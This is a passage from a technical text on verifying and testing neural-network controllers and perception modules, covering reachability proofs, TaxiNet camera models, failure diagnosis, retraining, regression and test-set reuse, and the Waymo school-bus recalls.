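Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower case, in which the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, so the aircraft would have to use that version. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, possibly between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

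### Reachability, one step at a time

Most tools work forwards, using reachability analysis. They calculate a set that contains every state the system could get into:

1. Start from a set of possible states.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the network's output for all of them.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound where those outputs could take the system before the next decision.
4. Treat the result as the new starting set, and repeat until the time limit.

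In symbols, each new set must satisfy

$$X_{t+1}\supseteq\{\,f(x,N(x)) : x\in X_t\,\}$$

where $X_t$ is the set after $t$ steps, $N$ is the network and $f$ gives the next state. The sign $\supseteq$ means that the calculated set may be too large but never too small. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the time limit. If one does, the danger may be real, or the set may just be too large.

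A braking example shows how quickly the sets can grow. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle, and once a second a network sets its speed to half the remaining distance per second. At 20 metres it drives at 10 m/s, and at 10 metres at 5 m/s. It never hits the obstacle, because it covers only half of the remaining distance each second. Now suppose the car starts between 20 and 24 metres away, and a simple tool bounds distance and speed separately:

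| Seconds | True distance (m) | Calculated distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 24 | 20 to 24 |
| 1 | 10 to 12 | 8 to 14 |
| 2 | 5 to 6 | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 3 | −4 to 9.5 |

After three seconds the tool can't rule out that the car has driven 4 metres past the obstacle. The error begins in the first step, where the tool combines the shortest distance, 20 metres, with the highest speed, 12 m/s, although a car 20 metres away in this example drives at 10 m/s. The calculated range of distances grows by half every second, while the true range halves.

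Splitting the starting range into pieces helps, but the number of pieces grows quickly. With pieces 1 metre wide, the proof succeeds for three seconds and fails at the fourth, and each further second needs pieces a third as wide. A better remedy is to keep track of the connection between distance and speed. The next distance is then $d-d/2=d/2$, which gives the true range at every step. Real tools use polynomials or linear bounds to preserve such connections, but only approximately in a network with hundreds of neurons.

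### What the tools could prove in 2026

An annual friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, tests these tools on systems that a neural network controls. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results, from four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and twelve benchmarks. Not every tool attempted every benchmark, so the table gives the best result from any of them:

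| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Requirement proved | Adaptive cruise control, cart on a spring, steered car, single pendulum, spacecraft attitude, quadrotor, robot navigation |
| Violation found | Aeroplane |
| Proved for some versions, violated in others | Double pendulum, vertical collision avoidance |
| Proved only for a smaller starting set | Spacecraft docking, balancing a pole on a cart |

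The docking benchmark has remained unsolved for another year. The spacecraft behaved well in simulation, but the set of reachable states that CORA calculated "explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof only with the range of starting velocities halved in both directions. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, because the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance from the other spacecraft. In the pole benchmark, the network makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and every decision can enlarge the calculated set. CORA succeeded with the starting range reduced to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, leaving 2.6% of the original starting set.

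The networks are small, with no more than about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The way a network is trained can make the proofs easier. In the navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to prove that a conventionally trained controller avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, but only 2.3 seconds for a controller trained to tolerate uncertainty about its own position. A team that expects to need a proof should consider this when deciding how to train the network.

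For the single pendulum, the verdict depended on a modelling choice. Three tools proved that the controller meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, found a violation by the same controller because it models the network's output as updating continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. The verdicts don't contradict each other, since they apply to different systems, but only verdicts based on the right timing are useful to an engineer.

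### Cameras and the missing definition

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can define the valid inputs as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but nobody can write a formula that covers every image that looks like a runway. A proof about a camera-based system therefore needs a model of what the camera and the network do in each state.

Two studies have each tried a different kind of model on TaxiNet, a network for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and in which direction it points. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. The studies used different versions of the network, so their results are not directly comparable.

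### A generator in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network, a generator. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for everything else that can vary, and produces a matching runway image. The generator and the controller network together form a single network with only four inputs, which the usual tools can analyse.

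The researchers divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the sharpest left and right turns that any generated image could cause, and the researchers then used the equations of motion to calculate which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most positions if it points roughly straight ahead. The analysis was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, probably because it had too little time to turn. They also proved that the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

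*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) relied on large simplifications to make its proof possible. It shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cut the number of input values from 216,000 to 128. It also replaced its first generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of runway.

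The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues tested this limit by searching for the generator's closest match to each training image. They found that an alternative generator drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out every image with a dash in view.

The test has two weaknesses as a basis for acceptance. It used the images on which the generator was trained, so a team would have to repeat it with images from a real camera on other days. The controller may also respond differently to two images even if their pixels are close. A stronger proof would let every pixel of each generated image vary by a small amount, and so cover any real image within that distance. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of variation in future work.

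In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the generator's two unexplained numbers with physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. Their smallest runway model has 50,000 weights and reproduced held-out images better than the original generator, which has 2.76 million.

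They also analysed a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Their method decided every cell: 6,536 were safe and 3,464 contained a failure. Working backwards from collisions settled more than half of the safe cells. Most of the failures are due to physics rather than to the network, because no controller could stop the car in time from roughly 32% of the starting states, even at full braking (about 8 m/s²).

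This complete result depends on an old generator that reproduces the road scene badly, scoring 0.449 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is perfect. A new generator for colour images scored 0.823, but the analysis with it has so far decided only 82% of the cells. Even to get that far, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the car's distance-estimating network with a simpler one. The original was more than twice as accurate, but in about ten hours on a graphics processor they could prove only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the replacement.

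### Measured errors in place of the camera

The second approach doesn't model images at all. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran a full-size TaxiNet with 24 layers on 11,108 labelled images and counted its errors. They sorted positions into five categories and headings into three. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
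|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then built a Markov chain, a model in which the system moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. The table and a similar one for position supply the probability of each estimate, and simple rules describe the controller and the aircraft. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead off the taxiway or to a heading error of more than 35 degrees.

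In the model's first step, an aircraft on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has a 27% chance of turning right because of a wrong estimate. If it does, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again in the second step, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. Including the much rarer failures to the left, the chance of failure within two decisions is about 1%. The real aircraft would not necessarily fail this often, because the model has only three headings and treats every turn as a jump from one to the next.

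This approach works for a network of any size, because the model contains only the network's errors. It also gives a probability, which a safety assessment can use directly. However, the result depends on how often each error occurs, whereas a proof with a generator covers every image in its set, however rare.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are a representative, independent sample and that conditions don't change. The chain also draws a new error at every step, although consecutive images usually show almost the same scene. If every wrong estimate carried over to the next image, the chance of exceeding 35 degrees in two decisions would be about 39% instead of 1%.

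The same problem affects a guard that the researchers added, which rejects images the network is likely to get wrong and takes another picture. The guard lowered the calculated failure probabilities. It passed 82.1% of the images, and the system stops trying after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, that happens about three times in 100 million. But if whatever spoils one image, such as low sun, also spoils the next nine, it could happen nearly 18% of the time.

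The error rates are uncertain too. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but their tool could not handle more than four steps within two hours.

### Testing the error rates somewhere new

Error rates also change with location and weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds a separate error model for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an existing model still applies.

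The model gives each error rate a range instead of a single value, and the proof uses the worst values in those ranges. The method then uses data collected in the new environment to calculate how likely the new error rates are to fall within the old ranges. The result is a nested claim, such as 70% confidence that the system succeeds at least 58% of the time.

They tried this on a simulated vehicle that must reach a target whose position it can only estimate. In four tests where the errors did not change, the confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. In all ten tests with a large shift in the errors, the confidence was zero, and the vehicle succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of its runs. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not say for certain whether the model still applied, but an engineer would most need help with those cases. They also report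 the median confidence over all states, so the model could fit badly in up to half of them. A safety case should also look at the worst states, especially those close to an accident.

### What a proof exchanges

A proof removes doubt about the cases inside its model and leaves doubt about the model. The team still has to test the model, and the test depends on the kind of proof:

| Proof | Main assumption | Test of the assumption |
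|---|---|---|
| Backward search from collisions | Aircraft turn and sensors work as modelled | Measure turn rates, delays and sensor errors in flight |
| Generator in place of the camera | The generator can draw every image that the camera will take | Search for close matches to new real images |
| Measured errors in place of the camera | Error rates stay the same, and errors don't persist | Measure again in each condition, on continuous recordings |

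This trade-off is usually worthwhile for aircraft dynamics, because a few test flights can show whether an aircraft turns at 3 degrees per second.

With a camera, much of the original testing problem comes back. Suppose a taxiing aircraft takes one image a second for 16 seconds, and one real image in 1,000 has no close match among the generated ones. Up to 1.6% of runs then include an image that the proof doesn't cover. To establish that at most one run in 100,000 does, the team would have to show that fewer than one image in 1.6 million lacks a match. That takes about 4.8 million independent images, all with a close match. Collecting them requires no safety driver or staged accidents, but they have to include rain, dusk and runways that don't appear in the generated images.

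Bensalem and colleagues want to combine the two kinds of evidence by using statistical guarantees about the learned module in an analysis of the whole system. This division seems right for cameras. The proof can establish how many perception errors the rest of the system can tolerate, and in what order. Tests on real images then have to show that worse sequences are rare enough.

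## What to do when an objective is missed

When verification shows that a module fails under some conditions, a team following AMLAS, the process described by Hawkins and colleagues, returns to training, to data collection or, for some findings, to the safety requirements. Returning to the wrong stage can waste months, so the team should first find out why the module failed.

### Finding the cause

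Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 80 of 1,000 children at night, and the limit is 1%. The table lists the usual causes in a sensible order to check them.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or test fault | Fresh labellers disagree with the original labels | Correct the test and score it again |
| Gap in the training data | Few misses on training images, many on new ones | New data and retraining |
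| Weak model | Many misses on the training images too | Redesign, or another sensor |
| Error in integration | Outputs differ or arrive late on the car's computer | Repair the connection and retest the whole system |
| Wrong objective | A simulated car with this miss rate still stops safely | Revised requirement |
| ODD too wide | Failures cluster in a condition that no affordable remedy handles | Narrower ODD |

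The labellers should check the labels first, because this takes little effort and every later step is pointless if the test is faulty. They should recheck a random sample of detected children as well as the misses, without knowing which is which, because rechecking only the misses biases the correction.

Comparing a detector's miss rates on training and test images helps identify the cause of a missed objective. If a car's detector misses 0.2% of the children in its training images but 8% of those in the test images, it needs more varied data. If it misses 7% in training and 8% in the test, more data of the same kind probably won't help. The network may be too small, or the camera may not collect enough light. When people can't find the child in the image either, the car needs another sensor, such as an infrared camera.

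To find integration errors, engineers run the module on the same recorded images in the laboratory and on the car's computer, then compare the outputs and their timing. A delay of 0.2 seconds does not change the outputs, but at 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres before the detection arrives.

The last two remedies change the team's claims about the module without changing the module itself. Because they are often the easiest way to turn a fail into a pass, the team has good reason to consider them last.

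One missed objective can have several causes. Suppose the labellers find that 12 of the 80 missed cases contain no child. Of the remaining 68, 48 involve dark raincoats, which hardly appear in the training data, and in the other 20 even a person cannot see the child in the image. Removing the 12 mislabelled cases gives a corrected miss rate of 68 in 988, or 6.9%. New images of raincoats could at best reduce it to 20 in 988, or 2%, which is still twice the limit. The team therefore knows before collecting any images that it will also need a better sensor or a narrower ODD.

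A runtime monitor suits failures that the module cannot avoid but other software can recognise, such as images too dark to use. The car also needs a safe response, for example slowing down. The monitor needs its own slice tests, as SMIRK's safety cage showed.

### Moving hazards from unknown to known

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a fault, treats this work as a cycle. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

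Suppose a test car brakes late for two people carrying a mattress that hides everything but their legs. The test moves this scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known hazardous group, and engineers can now work out what triggers the failure, how often it occurs and how much harm it could do. They then change the detector, add a safeguard or restrict the ODD, and test again with other people and other large objects. If the risk is now tolerable, the scenario moves to the known non-hazardous group. The cycle continues after release because real traffic keeps producing new scenarios.

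Nobody can count the unknown hazards, but a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing can estimate how often they will turn up:

$$\Pr(\text{next event is of a new kind})\approx\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{events recorded}}$$

If a fleet has recorded 400 near misses, and 12 kinds of near miss have occurred only once, about 3% of future near misses will be of a kind that nobody has recorded. This estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events, and it assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions. It also doesn't measure severity, and a 3% chance of a new kind of near miss might be tolerable if the risk is a scraped bumper but unacceptable if the risk is hitting a child.

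### Retraining on counterexamples

A directed search for failures can supply training data as well as test results. Tommaso Dreossi and colleagues proposed a systematic way to do this in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), using a car detector as their example:

1. A program composes artificial road images from a few settings, such as the background, the position of the cars and the brightness.
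2. The detector processes the images, and the program keeps those that it gets wrong.
3. The program records the settings of each failure in an "error table".
4. An analysis of the table shows which settings the failures share, and the program generates more images like them.
5. The team adds these images to the training data, retrains the detector and repeats the search.

The error table also helps with diagnosis. If most of the failures show a white car against a bright sky, the team can check on real photographs whether that combination causes them.

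A counterexample used for training can no longer serve as a test. Splitting the images at random still causes leakage, because variations on the same scene can end up in both the training and test sets, as neighbouring video images can. If the search returns 600 failures that are all variations on 12 scenes, the team could train on the failures from eight scenes and test on those from the other four.

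Adding too many counterexamples to the retraining data can make the detector overestimate how common those cases are. If pedestrians in fog appear in one image in 1,000 on the road but one in five in the retraining data, the detector may start to report pedestrians in any murky scene. After each round of retraining, the team should therefore check that the detector still meets the limit on needless stops, even if the original failure was a missed pedestrian.

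### Searching the next version for failures

Each retrained version needs a new search for failures, and most search algorithms start from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested whether earlier searches can help later ones. They also describe a related method by Wang, Nair and Althoff that alternates between training a system and searching it for failures, starting each search from the settings of the previous one.

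The search in Corso and Kochenderfer's study is itself a neural network. At each moment it scores the available disturbances, such as a pedestrian speeding up, by how well they are likely to lead to a failure. For a new version of the system, their method combines the scores from all earlier searches with those from a new one:

$$\hat Q(s)=w_0(s)\,\hat Q_{\text{new}}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i(s)\,\hat Q_i(s)$$

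Here $s$ is the current situation, $\hat Q_i$ contains the scores from the search on version $i$, and the weights $w$ add up to 1. The algorithm learns the weights separately for each situation, so it can rely on an old search at a junction and ignore it elsewhere.

One test of the combined search used a simulated car whose blind spot narrowed from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. On some versions, the combined search needed less than a tenth of the training steps of a fresh search. In a simple grid game with a learned player, it saved up to half the steps.

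Retraining only the last layer of the previous search network needed less computation and started well, but often ended up worse than a fresh search. When the systems in the grid game failed in very different ways, the basic combined method was also slower than starting again, until Corso and Kochenderfer added a step that adapts each old search to the new system.

The driving result probably overstates how well the method works. The car followed hand-written rules, and its blind spot got smaller but stayed in the same place, so later versions tended to fail where earlier ones had. A retrained neural network can start failing in entirely different situations. A team should first replay all its stored counterexamples, which takes almost no computing time, then reuse the old search, and still spend part of its computing time on a new one.

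### A better average can hide new failures

A regression is a new failure on a case that an earlier version handled correctly. Retraining adjusts all of a network's weights at once, so an improvement in one kind of scene can damage another. In this invented example, two versions of a detector process the same 10,000 encounters:

| Slice | Encounters | Old version missed | Fixed | Newly missed | New version missed |
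|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 7,000 | 21 | 14 | 2 | 9 |
| Adults at night | 2,000 | 40 | 21 | 3 | 22 |
| Children by day | 900 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Children at night | 100 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| All | 10,000 | 70 | 38 | 14 | 46 |

The new version misses a third fewer pedestrians overall, but its miss rate for children at night has risen from 4% to 11%. The slice scores also omit part of the change. By day, the new version misses one fewer child because it detects two that the old version missed but misses one that the old version detected.

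The counts are small, so the team should check whether chance could explain them. The two versions differ in nine encounters with children at night, and the new one is worse in eight. If they were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new version would occur about 2% of the time. With four slices to check, the chance that at least one would look this bad is up to about 8%. This doesn't prove that the new version is worse, but the team can keep the old version in service while it tests more encounters with children at night, so it should require evidence that the new version is no worse before switching.

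A workable rule is to require the retrained network to meet the limit in every slice and to have an engineer review each new failure that could have killed someone. Hardly any retrained network would pass a rule that forbids all regressions, because retraining nearly always changes which images a network gets wrong.

### What repeated testing does to a benchmark

Every retest gives a bad module another chance to pass by luck. If the chance is 5% each time, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is

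$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

Ten similar versions tested on the same test set tend to pass or fail together, so a lucky pass is less likely than if their results were independent. The greater danger is that developers train on the failures they have seen.

Using fresh test data after each failure prevents this kind of learning. It also lets the team release the old test set to developers, who need to see the failures to diagnose them. For a limit of one in 1,000, each retest requires another 3,000 encounters and still has a 5% chance of a lucky pass.

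Using a stricter threshold for each attempt limits the chance that a module passes by luck after repeated tests. If the team plans for ten attempts and wants the total chance of a wrong pass to stay below 5%, it can allow 0.5% per attempt. Each test then needs about 5,300 trials without a failure instead of 3,000. A team that can't say how many attempts it will need could start at 2.5% and halve the allowance for each new attempt. The first attempt then needs about 3,700 trials without a failure and the tenth about 9,900.

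Limiting access lets a team reuse one sealed test set, provided that developers learn very little from each attempt. The table assumes ten attempts, a limit of one failure in 1,000 and a total chance of a wrong pass below 5%:

| What developers learn after a failure | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Only that the module failed | 5,300 |
| Which of four slices had a failure | 27,400 |

In the first row, every failure gives developers the same feedback, "fail", so they could have planned all ten modules in advance. In the second row, there are 15 ways to fail, and each could lead developers to submit a different module next. By the tenth attempt, about 41 billion different modules are possible, and the test has to be long enough that probably none of the bad modules would pass. Real developers don't exploit feedback so thoroughly, but the example shows how quickly even coarse feedback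 can use up a test set.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a compromise, the reusable holdout, in 2015. A program holds the sealed data and compares each score on that data with the corresponding score on the training data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the sealed data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the sealed score with random noise added and counts this against a fixed budget. The method works for accuracies of around 90%, where noise of half a percentage point does little harm. It is much less suitable for a safety limit of one in 1,000, because the same noise would be five times the limit.

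Repeated testing has done less damage in research than these calculations might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image collections, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that had done better on the old test sets had an even larger lead on the new ones, which is the opposite of what years of overfitting to the old images would produce. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final scores in over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

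These results are only partly reassuring for a safety team. They concern average accuracy on large test sets, while a strict safety limit can depend on one or two failures, and developers could easily remove those one by one. The fall in accuracy on ImageNet is also a warning, because a module that just met a threshold on the old images would have missed it by more than ten points on new images collected in almost the same way.

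### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's problems with school buses involved a regression, an inadequate retest and a second cause. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stay stopped while children get on or off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, explains what went wrong.

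Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, a task that developers usually give to learned modules. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking a school bus when it had correctly stopped for the bus, and made the car drive on. Tests of the prediction module alone could easily have missed this, because the failure came from how another part of the system used its predictions.

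On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its vehicles passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). An incident in Atlanta led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus camera recordings. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found violations by Waymo vehicles in those recordings, and its bus drivers had reported none of them.

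In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in incidents of its cars passing school buses and traced the defect behind them. An internal committee ordered an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, a second committee, the Safety Board, considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided to issue a recall. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the defect.

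School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district counted five more violations between 5 and 20 November, although some of those cars may not yet have had the update. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient.

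In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a retest, and Waymo brought two cars. The test lasted just four hours, and two or three more violations followed. Even 100 encounters without an error would have shown only that the cars illegally passed fewer than about 3% of buses, and a parking lot lacks the traffic of a real street.

The next well-documented failure had a different cause, an error by the human backup. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Five human drivers also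 passed the bus. A retest of the recalled software could have gone perfectly without revealing this weakness.

The case is still open. NHTSA began a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 cars, and *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

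Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mainly during the winter. The record since March is also evidence of improvement. The 12 citations came within about 50 days. At that rate, there would have been about 36 more in the roughly 150 days from the end of March to early November, excluding the summer holiday. There were none, which suggests that the rate has fallen to less than a twelfth of its earlier level, provided that enforcement has stayed the same. But citations don't capture every violation, and the safety engineer Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded ones are probably a small part of the total, because many places have no cameras on their buses.

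Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 over freeway construction zones, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy in late November.

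Leaving the freeways narrows the ODD and removes the hazard immediately, before anyone has found the cause. The Austin district had asked for a similar remedy that restricted hours instead of roads. The best argument against that request is that passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Austin's bus cameras still record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Even so, pausing for about eight hours on school days seems the better choice while violations continue after a supposed fix, because the company no longer knows how often its cars will fail.

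### When to lower an objective

Sometimes the objective itself is wrong. The team may have made an arithmetic error, chosen a metric that has little to do with the hazard, or assumed that the backup performs worse than it does. One test of a change to the objective is whether the team would have made it if the module had passed. Nobody outside the team can apply this test to SMIRK's unexplained change from 1% to 3%.

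A legitimate change starts from the risk budget. In the earlier example, the detector could miss one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, on the assumption that the backup brake fails in 1% of those misses. Suppose the detector achieves only one in 40,000. If a better backup fails in 0.4% of the misses, the permitted rate rises to

$$m=\frac{10^{-8}\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1\times 0.004}=2.5\times 10^{-5}$$

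which is exactly one in 40,000. The total risk stays the same, but the team now has to prove the 0.4%, which takes about 750 detector misses without a backup failure.

The team could get the same result by raising the detector's share of the tolerable risk from 10% to 25%. This leaves less for the car's other parts, and the engineers responsible for the whole car have to decide whether it is enough, because the detector's developers can't know.

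If changing a limit would raise the total risk, the decision belongs to whoever accepted the original level of risk, often a regulator. Developers can propose the change and supply the evidence, but they shouldn't approve it, since they have the most to gain from a pass. The approval should record the old limit, the new limit and the reason for the change. The team should then test the module on fresh data, because a limit chosen after seeing the score will fit that score.

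Deciding how much say to give the people exposed to the risk is harder. Waymo had separate committees for the urgent fix and the recall, but both were internal. The school district could only ask for a pause, while California's regulator could order the cars off the freeway.
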